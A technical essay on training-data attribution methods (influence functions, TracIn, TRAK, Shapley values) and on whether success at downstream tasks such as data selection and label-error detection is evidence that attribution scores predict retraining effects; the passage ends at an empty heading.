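# Downstream Task Success as Evidence of Training-Data Attribution Quality

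## What an attribution score claims and how the claim can be tested

Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to a chosen behavior of a trained model. A model, such as an image classifier or a language model, has many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its training data. The final parameters, and therefore the model's behavior, depend on that data. When a model gives a wrong answer or develops an unwanted behavior, its developers would like to know which examples contributed to it.

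A training example is one item the model learned from, such as an image with its label, a web document, or an instruction paired with a response. The query is the test input, output, or set of examples for which someone wants to attribute the model's behavior. The calculation requires a single number, so a researcher chooses one to represent the behavior, such as the loss on the query or the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer. This number, the behavior surrogate, is $f$ in the formulas below.

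*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a query and a training set and returns one real number per training example, indicating its importance. Even a function that returns random numbers could fit this definition. The scores become meaningful only when we specify what "importance" predicts, which is usually what would happen if the model were trained on different data.

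### The counterfactual effect

The simplest version concerns one example. Train the model on all $n$ examples and call the resulting parameters $\hat\theta$. Delete the example $z$, train again by the same recipe, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the query is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

If $f$ is the loss on the query, a positive difference means the model does worse on the query without $z$, so $z$ helped.

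Leave-one-out measures one kind of counterfactual effect, which is the change in a model's behavior when it is retrained on data altered in some stated way. The effect depends on the alteration. Suppose the training set holds two copies of the only document that mentions a fact. Deleting either copy alone changes almost nothing, but deleting both may remove the model's knowledge of the fact. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) object on these grounds that leave-one-out can give near-zero influence to examples that are influential together.

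A case from Koh and Liang (2017), *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, illustrates what a good score can do. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. They first removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. Attribution scores for one misjudged child showed the cause, because each of the four training children scored 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example in the ranking.

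### The influence function

Computing every leave-one-out effect directly takes $n$ extra training runs. This is already impractical for the 55,000 handwritten digits in Koh and Liang's experiments, and it is infeasible for a language model. Koh and Liang brought the influence function, a shortcut from robust statistics, into deep learning.

The idea is to change the weight of an example slightly instead of deleting it. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, so that the parameters become

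$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, \bar L(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\big],$$

where $L(z,\theta)$ is the training loss on the single example $z$ and $\bar L(\theta)$ is the average of that loss over the whole training set. Calculus gives the rate at which the solution moves as $\epsilon$ leaves zero: it is $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the average training loss. The chain rule carries this movement over to the query:

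$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}_f(z)$. No retraining takes place.

The formula has three factors. The query gradient, $\nabla_\theta f$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters changes the query's behavior fastest. The training gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, gives the direction and strength of the push that $z$ exerts on the parameters. It tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly, so a mislabeled or odd example can score high against many queries. The inverse Hessian, which sits between the two gradients, accounts for the rest of the training set. The influence is small if a push from $z$ would raise the loss on many other examples, because fitting those examples keeps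 the parameters from moving far, and large if the push would barely change their loss.

Koh and Liang tested what each part of the formula contributes by leaving it out, using a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training-loss term, the formula overestimated the influence of many examples. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt, but many of the harmful images were actually 7s. With both removed, the formula becomes a scaled inner product of the training and test images, which measures how similar they look, and it tracked influence poorly.

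When $f$ is the query loss, a positive $\mathcal{I}_f$ means that more weight on $z$ raises the loss, so the example is harmful (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). Most methods flip the sign so that a high score marks an example that supports the behavior.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks don't reliably meet any of these conditions. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it converges. The Hessian may then have negative eigenvalues or no inverse. The standard fix is to replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that never has negative eigenvalues, and add damping, a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, to guarantee that the inverse exists.

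The repair changes what the score predicts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, state that influence functions in neural networks match the retraining counterfactual poorly. On their account, which follows earlier work by Bae and others, the formula approximates a more local quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. This is the change that results from adjusting the already trained model to fit $z$ slightly better or worse, with penalties that keep its parameters and outputs close to their original values. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against this local quantity and left open how well it captures the effects of training itself. An influence score for a large network can therefore estimate the local quantity accurately and still mispredict the effect of retraining.

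### Other ways of computing a score

Most of the methods in current use keep the two gradients and differ in what they put between them.

Gradient similarity is either the dot product of the training gradient and the query gradient or their cosine, which compares only their directions.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints, which are snapshots of the parameters saved during training:

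$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i),$$

where $q$ is the query, $\theta_i$ a checkpoint and $\eta_i$ the learning rate (the step size) at that point. The sum approximates the total fall in the query's loss at those steps of training that used $z$. It thus describes the run that took place, and becomes a prediction about a run without $z$ only on the further assumption that the other steps would have gone much the same way.

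EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces the computation needed to invert the middle matrix of the influence function. It treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

TRAK, from Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a formula for leave-one-out effects that statisticians had long used for logistic regression. It then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero.

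In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapt the TracIn sum to the way developers fine-tune language models. They replace the training gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimizer for such models, would make from it. They also use cosine similarity instead of the dot product, because they found that the dot product heavily favored short examples. To save memory, they compute the gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress them by random projection. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats the resulting vectors as one of three ways to encode a text, and computes the same cosine similarity between query and candidate for all three.

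Researchers compare these methods with similarity baselines, which rank training examples by their resemblance to the query without estimating the effect of training on them. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same ranking for a model trained on none of the texts. Representation similarity compares the internal activations, or embeddings, that the model computes for the training example and for the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, includes both and marks them as non-attribution baselines.

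### Checking scores against retrained models

If an attribution score is a prediction about retraining, retraining the model tests it directly. Three retraining measures are common, and they test different parts of a method's ranking.

Leave-one-out correlation tests the scores of single examples. The experimenter removes one example, retrains, records the change in $f$, repeats this for many examples and correlates the changes with the scores. For logistic regression on the digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86. However, the comparison covered only the examples with the largest estimated influence (500 for the regression, 100 for the network), so influential examples that the method had missed could not lower the correlation. For the network, the experimenters also continued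 training from the existing parameters after removing each point, which is closer to testing the local effect of removal than the effect of retraining from scratch. In a large model, the effect of one example can easily be smaller than the random variation between two training runs, which makes it hard to measure.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, avoids single points by removing a great deal of data at once. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of the examples, and train a model on each. For every subset, predict the query's behavior by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. Then compare the order of the predictions with the order of the actual outputs:

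$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i:\, z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders agree completely and is near 0 when they are unrelated. With three subsets whose summed scores are 4, 3 and 1 and whose retrained models give outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the LDS is 1. If the first two outputs trade places it falls to 0.5.

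Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to average out randomness, for a total of 500 training runs. They averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries. TRAK with 100 models reached an LDS of about 0.36 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, which was among the best results for the compute it used.

Because each example falls into about half of the subsets, LDS tests the ranking as a whole, and one misplaced example hardly matters unless its score is enormous. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rank correlation ignores scale, so LDS does not penalize scores that are all ten times too large. It also notes that summing the scores assumes additivity, meaning that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects. The two copies of a document in the earlier example violate that assumption.

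A removal-and-retraining test deletes the training examples a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much the behavior weakens. Deleting the lowest-ranked examples should strengthen it. Park and colleagues ran this test on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 highest-scoring training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and averaged the results over ten retraining runs. Removing TRAK's top-ranked examples lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for removing the pair's nearest neighbors in the model's own embedding space. Removing TracIn's top-ranked examples had no significant effect. A variant called brittleness searches for the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction.

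A method can correctly identify the most influential training examples and still rank the rest poorly. Grosse and colleagues estimated that influence in their language models was spread over many sequences. Where that holds, a method could pick out the strongest twenty examples, pass a removal test, and still order the remaining millions no better than chance. Conversely, scores that are right on average over random halves of the data may put the wrong few examples at the top. The claim that a method "predicts retraining" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies which change to the data it predicts the effect of.

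### From applications to evaluation metrics

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls leave-one-out correlation, LDS and brittleness application-agnostic metrics. They test predictions about retrained models, regardless of how the scores will be used. Application-specific metrics measure success at a downstream task, a practical job done with the scores. Four such tasks dominate the literature.

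- **Data selection:** choose a subset of the available data, train on it, and see how well the resulting model performs on a target.
- **Label-error detection:** rank the training examples so that the wrongly labeled ones come first.
- **Fact tracing:** given a fact that a language model states, retrieve the training texts that express it.
- **Behavior removal:** find the examples behind an unwanted behavior, such as toxic replies, and filter them out.

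Data selection experiments train a new model, as retraining-based measures do, but they test whether that model is good, or better than one trained on a rival method's selection. They can succeed even when the attribution scores would have predicted the size of the improvement poorly.

These tasks first appeared as demonstrations. Koh and Liang compare influence functions with leave-one-out retraining under "Validation and Extensions". They correct mislabeled emails later, under "Use Cases", which also contains the hospital example. The email task shows what one can do with an influence function whose accuracy they had already examined by other means.

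Three years later, Garima and colleagues opened their evaluation with the same task, which they adopted from two earlier papers, including Koh and Liang's. They rank training examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example. Their "evaluation metric" is the fraction of mislabeled examples that appears early in the ranking. They reason that a mislabeled example is an outlier that strongly supports its own wrong label, so an effective method should rank it near the top. This is a plausible reason to expect accurate scores to produce success at the task, but the metric requires the reverse inference, from success to accurate scores. They concede in a footnote that mislabeled examples can also be found without any notion of influence.

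The shift went further with language models. Xia and colleagues designed LESS for data selection from the start and compared it with other selection methods by the accuracy of models trained on the chosen 5% of the data. Jiao and colleagues then built *DATE-LM*, which has a public leaderboard, entirely from downstream tasks (data selection, filtering toxic or biased examples, and fact tracing). They present performance on these tasks as a measure of attribution quality. A large part of their argument is that LDS needs hundreds of retrained models, which they consider infeasible at greater scale. They add that leave-one-out tests would in any case be insufficient for measuring how useful a method is in a particular application, and they describe the two kinds of evaluation as complementary.

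The compute needed for retraining also limits how well anyone can tune a method. Wang and colleagues found that raising the damping term from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function, and that the best settings varied between datasets and models. A developer without the compute to retrain has no direct way to find good settings, and a downstream task is the obvious substitute.

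Almost from the beginning, researchers have questioned whether downstream task success can stand in for attribution quality. Park and colleagues accept that an auxiliary task can be a useful proxy, but warn that the result may depend too much on the task's details. Wang and colleagues say that application-specific metrics give only a partial picture of attribution quality. Deng and colleagues call the relevance of label-error detection to evaluating attribution "questionable", since the usual procedure measures only each example's influence on itself.

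Methods derived from the influence function find mislabeled emails and select data that trains better models, often with a tiny fraction of the compute that a retraining test would need. The question remains whether these successes support the claim that the methods' scores predict what retraining would do.

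## The argument from usefulness to accuracy, premise by premise

The argument from task success to accurate scores has three steps:

1. If a method's scores accurately predict the effects of retraining, they will probably succeed at the downstream task.
2. The scores succeeded at the task.
3. Therefore, the scores probably predict the effects of retraining accurately.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because scores that predict retraining badly might succeed too. The argument needs a further premise: inaccurate scores would probably have failed. How much a success proves depends on how the two success rates compare, and Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Write $A$ for "the scores are accurate" and $S$ for "the scores succeed at the task". Then

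$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(\text{not }A\mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 0.50 chance of being accurate before the experiment, and accurate methods succeed at the task 90% of the time. A success then raises that probability to only 0.53 if inaccurate methods succeed 80% of the time, but to 0.82 if they succeed 20% of the time.

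In the 80% case, a failure would be stronger evidence than a success. One failure would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.33, while three independent successes would raise it only to 0.59. Successes at different tasks are often not independent, because one signal, such as resemblance to the query, can produce all of them.

Researchers can learn how often inaccurate scores succeed by running methods that don't estimate training effects. Jiao and colleagues warn that the literature may overlook such baselines. In some applications in their benchmark, these baselines, including classifiers built on language models, match or beat the attribution methods. Jiao and colleagues also warn that a result can reflect parts of the experiment other than the scores, such as a sampling rule that enforces diversity or the wording of a prompt. The strength of the evidence also depends on which baseline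 a method beats. Many kinds of inaccurate score can beat random selection. If a method beats the best similarity baseline, similarity of that kind doesn't account for its result, although another signal, such as high loss, still might.

### Accurate about what

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states precisely what attribution scores can be accurate about. It defines influence relative to three choices, which together it calls a specification: the behavior to measure, the intervention on the training example (such as deleting it or giving it more weight), and the training process that then produces a new model.

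To see how much these choices matter, they trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The model is simple enough for exact calculation. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the query loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the query's logit, the model's raw output for a class. Deleting examples and upweighting them also gave different rankings. The effects of a single training step were nearly uncorrelated with the effects of re-optimizing the model, as calculated with the inverse Hessian.

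Most of these disagreements have nothing to do with approximation error. Two methods can each compute their own target quantity exactly and still rank the data differently. So even if success on a task showed that a method's scores accurately measured something, it would not show that they measured the effect of deleting examples and retraining.

### Success without accuracy

An invented example shows how inaccurate scores can succeed. Six candidate training examples have the following true effects on a query. A positive number is an improvement, and the effects are additive. A similarity baseline gives each candidate a score.

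| Candidate | True effect | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −4 | 8 |
| 6 | −6 | 7 |

Choosing the two examples with the highest similarity scores gives the best two, because candidates 1 and 2 are the top two in both columns. Over all six candidates, however, the correlation between the columns is only 0.14.

That number is also what a version of the linear datamodeling score would report. Draw random subsets of a fixed size $k$ from the $n$ candidates, and add up the true effects $t_i$ and the scores $s_i$ in each subset. The covariance between the two sums is

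$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i-\bar t)(s_i-\bar s).$$

The variances of the two sums contain the same factor, which cancels from the correlation, so the Pearson correlation between the sums equals the Pearson correlation between the columns. LDS uses rank correlation instead, which is 0.33 over the twenty possible subsets of three.

The success also depends on the number of examples chosen. When the task is to choose four, the similarity baseline picks candidates 1, 2, 5 and 6, whose effects total −1. The best four total 10, and a random four average a total of 0. An experimenter who tested only the smaller budget would not see this failure.

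Candidates 5 and 6 expose a general weakness, which is that similarity carries no information about whether a related example helps or harms. Logistic regression shows why. One training step of size $\eta$ on an example with features $x$ and label $y$ (0 or 1) changes the logit of a query with features $x_q$ by

$$-\eta\,(\sigma-y)\,\langle x,x_q\rangle,$$

where $\sigma$ is the probability that the model currently gives to label 1. Take $\sigma=0.7$. With the label 1, the example raises the query's logit by $0.3\,\eta\,\langle x,x_q\rangle$. If someone mislabels the same example as 0, it lowers the logit by $0.7\,\eta\,\langle x,x_q\rangle$. The effect has changed sign and more than doubled in size, while the similarity $\langle x,x_q\rangle$ is exactly what it was.

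Li and colleagues derive the same structure for larger models. To a first approximation, an example's influence combines a signal from the behavior under study, a signal from the example's own training loss, and a term for how the two inputs interact in the network. Representation similarity leaves out both signals, but they show that it is still the exact effect of an artificial intervention, a single step on an extra loss that ignores the example's label. When they added the two signals back, they closed much of the gap between similarity and the methods that use training gradients.

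The missing sign matters little when nearly all the candidates would help. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) provides an experiment of this kind. Its InfoLoss method scores a group of training examples by how much more uncertain an approximate model becomes about the query without the group. A related method, InfoGain, scores a group by how much uncertainty it would remove if it were the only training data. In the paper's approximation, the uncertainty depends on the inputs but not the training labels, and the scores have no sign.

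For 100 test images that a network classified correctly, the experimenters removed each method's top-ranked training images, retrained, and counted how many of the 100 the new networks got wrong. On CIFAR-10, the unsigned scores matched or slightly beat TRAK, the best of the established methods there. But each method could choose only from training images with the same label as the test image, which excluded most of the images likely to push the prediction the other way. The experimenters acknowledge that this restriction may have amplified their methods' results. Scores that lack information about sign can therefore also do well on a retraining test, if the choice of candidate images makes that information unnecessary.

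A second experiment by Tailor and colleagues reversed the ranking of the established methods. They planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by adding a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1% of the training images, 50 from each class, and relabeling those images as the next class. The trained network then misclassified almost any test image with the pattern. Given such an image, each method had to find the 50 training images responsible. Representation similarity put 98.5% of them in its top 50. TRAK, which had outperformed representation similarity in the removal test, found 0.9%, about the same as a random ranking. EK-FAC found 5.8%.

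Success on this task would be weak evidence that a method does well at removal and retraining. It could even be evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio below one. Redundancy may partly explain why the gradient-based methods failed. Since 50 images teach the same trigger, deleting any one of them might change very little.

### Accuracy without success

The first step of the argument, that accurate scores would probably succeed, can also fail. Suppose a training set contains an example A, its duplicate A′ and an unrelated example B. A model trained on A, A′ or both has a performance of 5. Adding B raises performance by 1, regardless of which other examples are used.

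Deleting A or A′ alone doesn't change performance because the other copy remains, while deleting B lowers it by 1. The exact leave-one-out scores for (A, A′, B) are therefore (0, 0, 1). A developer who can keep only one example and trusts these scores keeps B and gets a performance of 1, whereas keeping A or A′ would give 5.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this mistake by considering what each example adds to every possible subset of the others. For a utility function $v$, which gives the performance of a model trained on each subset, the Shapley value of example $i$ is

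$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\|S|=k-1}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ examples. It averages the gain from adding $i$ first within each subset size and then across the sizes. A gains 5 when added to nothing. Added to one other example it gains 0 (if that example is A′) or 5 (if it is B), for an average of 2.5. Added to both it gains 0. The average of 5, 2.5 and 0 is 2.5, and A′ has the same value by symmetry. B always gains 1.

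The exact Shapley values are therefore (2.5, 2.5, 1). A developer who uses them to keep one example chooses correctly, but one who keeps two gets A and A′, worth 5, instead of A and B, worth 6. Leave-one-out scores rank B first, followed by either copy of A, so they lead to the wrong choice for one example and the right choice for two. Although the scores are exact, both wrong choices are worth less than the average random choice, which is about 3.7 for one example and 5.7 for two.

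Both calculations are correct. The scores measure an example's effect on the full training set, or its average effect over many training sets, but the developer needs to know which set of a given size works best.

Larger experiments show the same gap. Tailor and colleagues used attribution scores to choose a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the whole training set. For each established method, they averaged the scores over 500 query images and kept the top-ranked training images. A network trained on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 reached 30.8% accuracy. Selections of the same size gave 23.2% with EK-FAC and 15.7% with TRAK, although TRAK had been among the strongest methods in the removal test on the same dataset. InfoGain, which picks images one at a time and takes account of those already picked, reached 35.3%.

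Much of the shortfall came from selecting too many images of some classes and too few of others. With a quota for each class, the established methods improved substantially but stayed below InfoGain. This modest change to the selection rule increased success without making the underlying scores any more accurate.

### When Shapley values select well

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, work out when correct Shapley values lead to good selections. Data Shapley assigns each training example its Shapley value, usually with accuracy on a validation set as the utility. Some earlier studies found that choosing the highest-valued examples clearly beat random selection, while others found no advantage.

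They set up the choice between two subsets, $S_1$ and $S_2$, as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that $v(S_1)\ge v(S_2)$, and the alternative is that $v(S_1)<v(S_2)$. The person choosing knows the exact Shapley value of every example but nothing else about $v$, and may use any rule to decide, including a random one. The rule's true-negative rate is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, in the worst case over all utility functions for which the null hypothesis is true. Its true-positive rate is the probability that it correctly rejects the null hypothesis, again in the worst case. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that no rule can do better:

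$$\text{TrueNeg}+\text{TruePos}\le 1.$$

The proof relies on how much information Shapley values discard. A utility function on $n$ examples has $2^n-1$ values, one for each nonempty subset, but only $n$ Shapley values, so many utility functions share the same Shapley values. Wang, Yang and colleagues show that for any two subsets $S_1$ and $S_2$ and any list of Shapley values, there is a utility function with those Shapley values under which $S_1$ is at least as good as $S_2$, and another under which $S_2$ is better.

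Their example has three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each owner holds data from a different source, so any two owners give a utility of 2/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both hold the same two sources and owner 3 holds the remaining one. Owners 1 and 2 still give 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 give 1. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so we can't tell from the values that owners 1 and 3 are a better pair than owners 1 and 2 in the second case. The duplicated data has the same role as A′ above. The result also holds for leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf value, another way of averaging an example's contributions.

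This worst-case theorem allows every possible utility function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce, so it does not imply that Data Shapley usually selects at random. But it means that any guarantee must depend on the structure of the utility function as well as on the values.

Wang, Yang and colleagues identify two structures that suffice. One is a training set that divides into clean and bad examples such that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility. Selecting as many examples as there are clean ones by Shapley value is then optimal. The other is a class they call monotonically transformed modular functions:

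$$v(S)=f\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big),$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. For these functions Data Shapley is optimal at every budget. Whether a kernel classifier gets one validation point right is a function of this kind, because the classifier adds up a weighted vote from each training example and checks the sign of the total. Accuracy on many validation points averages many such functions with different weights, and the average need not belong to the class.

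The example with duplicates falls outside it. A alone is worth more than B alone, so A and its duplicate A′ would each need a larger weight than B. Adding A′ to A would then have to be at least as good as adding B to A, but A and A′ together give 5, while A and B give 6.

For other utility functions, they propose a heuristic that fits the best function of the class to the subset utilities already measured while estimating the Shapley values, then checks how well that function predicts the utility of new subsets. A small prediction error suggests that Data Shapley will select data well. They also prove that the best attainable error is small when similar training subsets produce models with similar utility.

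Their experiments used logistic regression and estimated Shapley values from 40,000 measured utilities. On clean data, subsets with high Shapley values did only slightly better than the average random subset, or did worse, and fell far short of the best of 50,000 random subsets. As the experimenters flipped more of the labels, Data Shapley improved, and at high proportions of flipped labels it came close to or surpassed the best random subset. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, Data Shapley tended to select better subsets when the heuristic's fitting error was smaller. When the error was large, performance varied widely and the heuristic was not very informative. The experimenters are less confident in using the heuristic to compare datasets from different domains.

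In the label-flipping experiment, selection performance went from roughly random to excellent because the data changed, while the estimator and its sampling budget stayed the same. Much of the success on the noisy datasets depended on there being obviously bad examples to avoid, so someone who saw only those datasets might give too much credit to the quality of the values. The experimenters also measured performance on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, so the results don't show how well the selections would generalize.

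### Group effects that sums miss

Selecting the top-ranked examples assumes that a group is worth the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity comes from the approximation behind influence functions, which treats the behavior as changing in a straight line as the parameters move. Retraining has no such property. They add the next term of the expansion, so that the predicted effect of removing a group $S$ on a loss $f$ becomes

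$$\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $u_S$ is the sum of the parameter shifts that influence functions assign to the members of $S$, and $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The second term is a sum over pairs of examples. In the analysis of classifiers, two similar examples with the same label are usually redundant, so the sum of their scores overstates the benefit of adding both. Two similar examples with different labels complement each other, because together they help the model learn the boundary between the classes.

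To test the formula, Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch, and compared the actual and predicted changes on six combinations of dataset and model. The rank correlation for summed influence scores ranged from strong to almost zero. The extra term improved the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. TRAK and TracIn scores, summed in the usual way, did about as well as the uncorrected influence function.

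The pairwise correction also improved selection. On two sets of small images, the examples with the highest summed influence trained worse models than randomly chosen ones, and at small budgets on handwritten digits they came from only a few classes. With the correction, selection beat random at every budget. The pattern held for instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, where average test performance was 57.31 for summed influence, 63.00 for random selection and 66.85 with the correction. In these experiments, making the scores more accurate for groups made them more useful, which supports the first step of the argument. The accuracy had to be for groups, because good estimates for single examples would not have fixed the redundancy.

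Sums can also hide effects that cancel. Two examples with estimated effects of +10 and −10 have the same sum as two examples with effects of 0. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures this hidden variation as half the variance of the scores within a group, which is 50 for the first pair and 0 for the second. In experiments on three small models, groups with more variation tended to have larger errors in their summed estimates, although the measure doesn't bound the error. The experiments used the local proximal Bregman response as the reference for the true effect, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for full retraining.

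*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more basic question of whether any set of fixed scores could predict group effects well. It fits predictors directly to the results of retraining. A linear datamodel adds up a fixed contribution from each group of training data present. The paper's alternative can represent effects that depend on combinations of groups, such as a model answering a question only if its training data includes at least one source for each of several facts.

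The researchers trained small transformers on subsets of 24 groups of data for a task that requires chaining three relations. Some groups were redundant because they taught the same relation, while others taught different relations that a model needed together. After 1,024 training runs, the linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.669 on new subsets, compared with 0.071 for the best model that accounted for combinations of groups. The researchers had built this task to contain strong interactions. The difference was smaller when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual associations. There, the linear datamodel explained 0.579 of the variance in held-out results, and a single model that accounted for combinations explained 0.668.

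The linear datamodel had access to actual retraining results, so its large error on the constructed task comes mostly from the limits of adding fixed scores. A low LDS can have the same cause, because LDS also tests sums of scores.

Better prediction did not always lead to better selection, either. On a 12-group version of the task, one of the new models was much better than the others at recovering which groups were useful together. Yet when Heidari and colleagues ranked whole subsets by predicted performance, the top subset from several methods contained all the necessary relations. They conclude that a model can select useful subsets without accurately reconstructing how performance depends on the data.

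### Three views of what attribution is for

If the aim of attribution is to make better decisions about data, usefulness is itself the goal, and nobody needs to infer accuracy from it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging attribution by its "utility for pretraining decisions", and in particular by whether it leads developers to general properties of good data that they can reuse on new collections.

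They set a demanding standard. A rule derived from attribution must beat less compute-intensive selection methods on new data when both have the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule. They accept that their position fails if such rules do not outperform those methods. Their position paper proposes this test but reports no new experiments.

Matlin and colleagues also argue that a comparison showing that a change to the data helps does not establish that the reason for the change was right, or that the same policy will work elsewhere. Nor does an accurate account of which data shaped a model establish which data it should be trained on next. Documents that taught a skill may be redundant once the model has learned it, and documents that contributed little may become valuable once the model has the background to learn from them.

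On another view, the purpose of attribution is counterfactual prediction. Heo and colleagues call leave-one-out retraining the conceptual gold standard, and Li and colleagues define influence as a counterfactual quantity. Someone who asks whether a set of copyrighted books changed a model's answers, or whether deleting certain documents would have prevented a dangerous behavior, is asking about a model trained on different data. A method that selects excellent training data can't be used to answer these questions unless its scores also predict the effect of removing those texts. Li and colleagues add that such predictions should be checked only against a reference that uses the same behavior, intervention and training process.

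A third aim is to find the training data that a model represents as similar to its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) adopt this aim in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They call the retrieval of similar training text "training data attribution" and state that they do not claim training influence. Such a system can help users who want to know what kind of material an answer resembles or to read related sources. The objection that similarity fails to predict the effects of retraining does not apply to this aim.

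Madsen and colleagues say that, for this aim, the similarity scores must reflect the model's actual representation instead of a measure imposed from outside. They say this holds automatically when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the model's predictions. However, the index they describe stores vectors from the encoder of a separate model that labels text with concepts. Whether the results meet their standard therefore depends on how well Steerling-8B's own representations correspond to those vectors.

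They also report checking the index, which covers about 11 billion passages. For a sample of 1,000 passages, the approximate search returned the passage itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the search works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the retrieved text influenced the model.

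## Similarity as the rival explanation

When an attribution method succeeds at a downstream task, the usual alternative explanation is that its scores only measure similarity. In a loose sense, this is true of nearly every method in use, since a gradient dot product measures how alike two gradients are. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often call influence measures similarity metrics and vice versa, and it reserves "data-similarity" for rankings that never use the model's outputs.

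An attribution score is merely a similarity score if it depends only on how alike the training input and the query input are. Such a score would stay the same if the training example had a different label, or if the researcher asked about a different behavior on the same query. The distinction between similarity and attribution is less sharp for language models because the text is both the input and the target, so a ranking by shared words also reflects part of what the model learned to predict.

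### A gradient score in three factors

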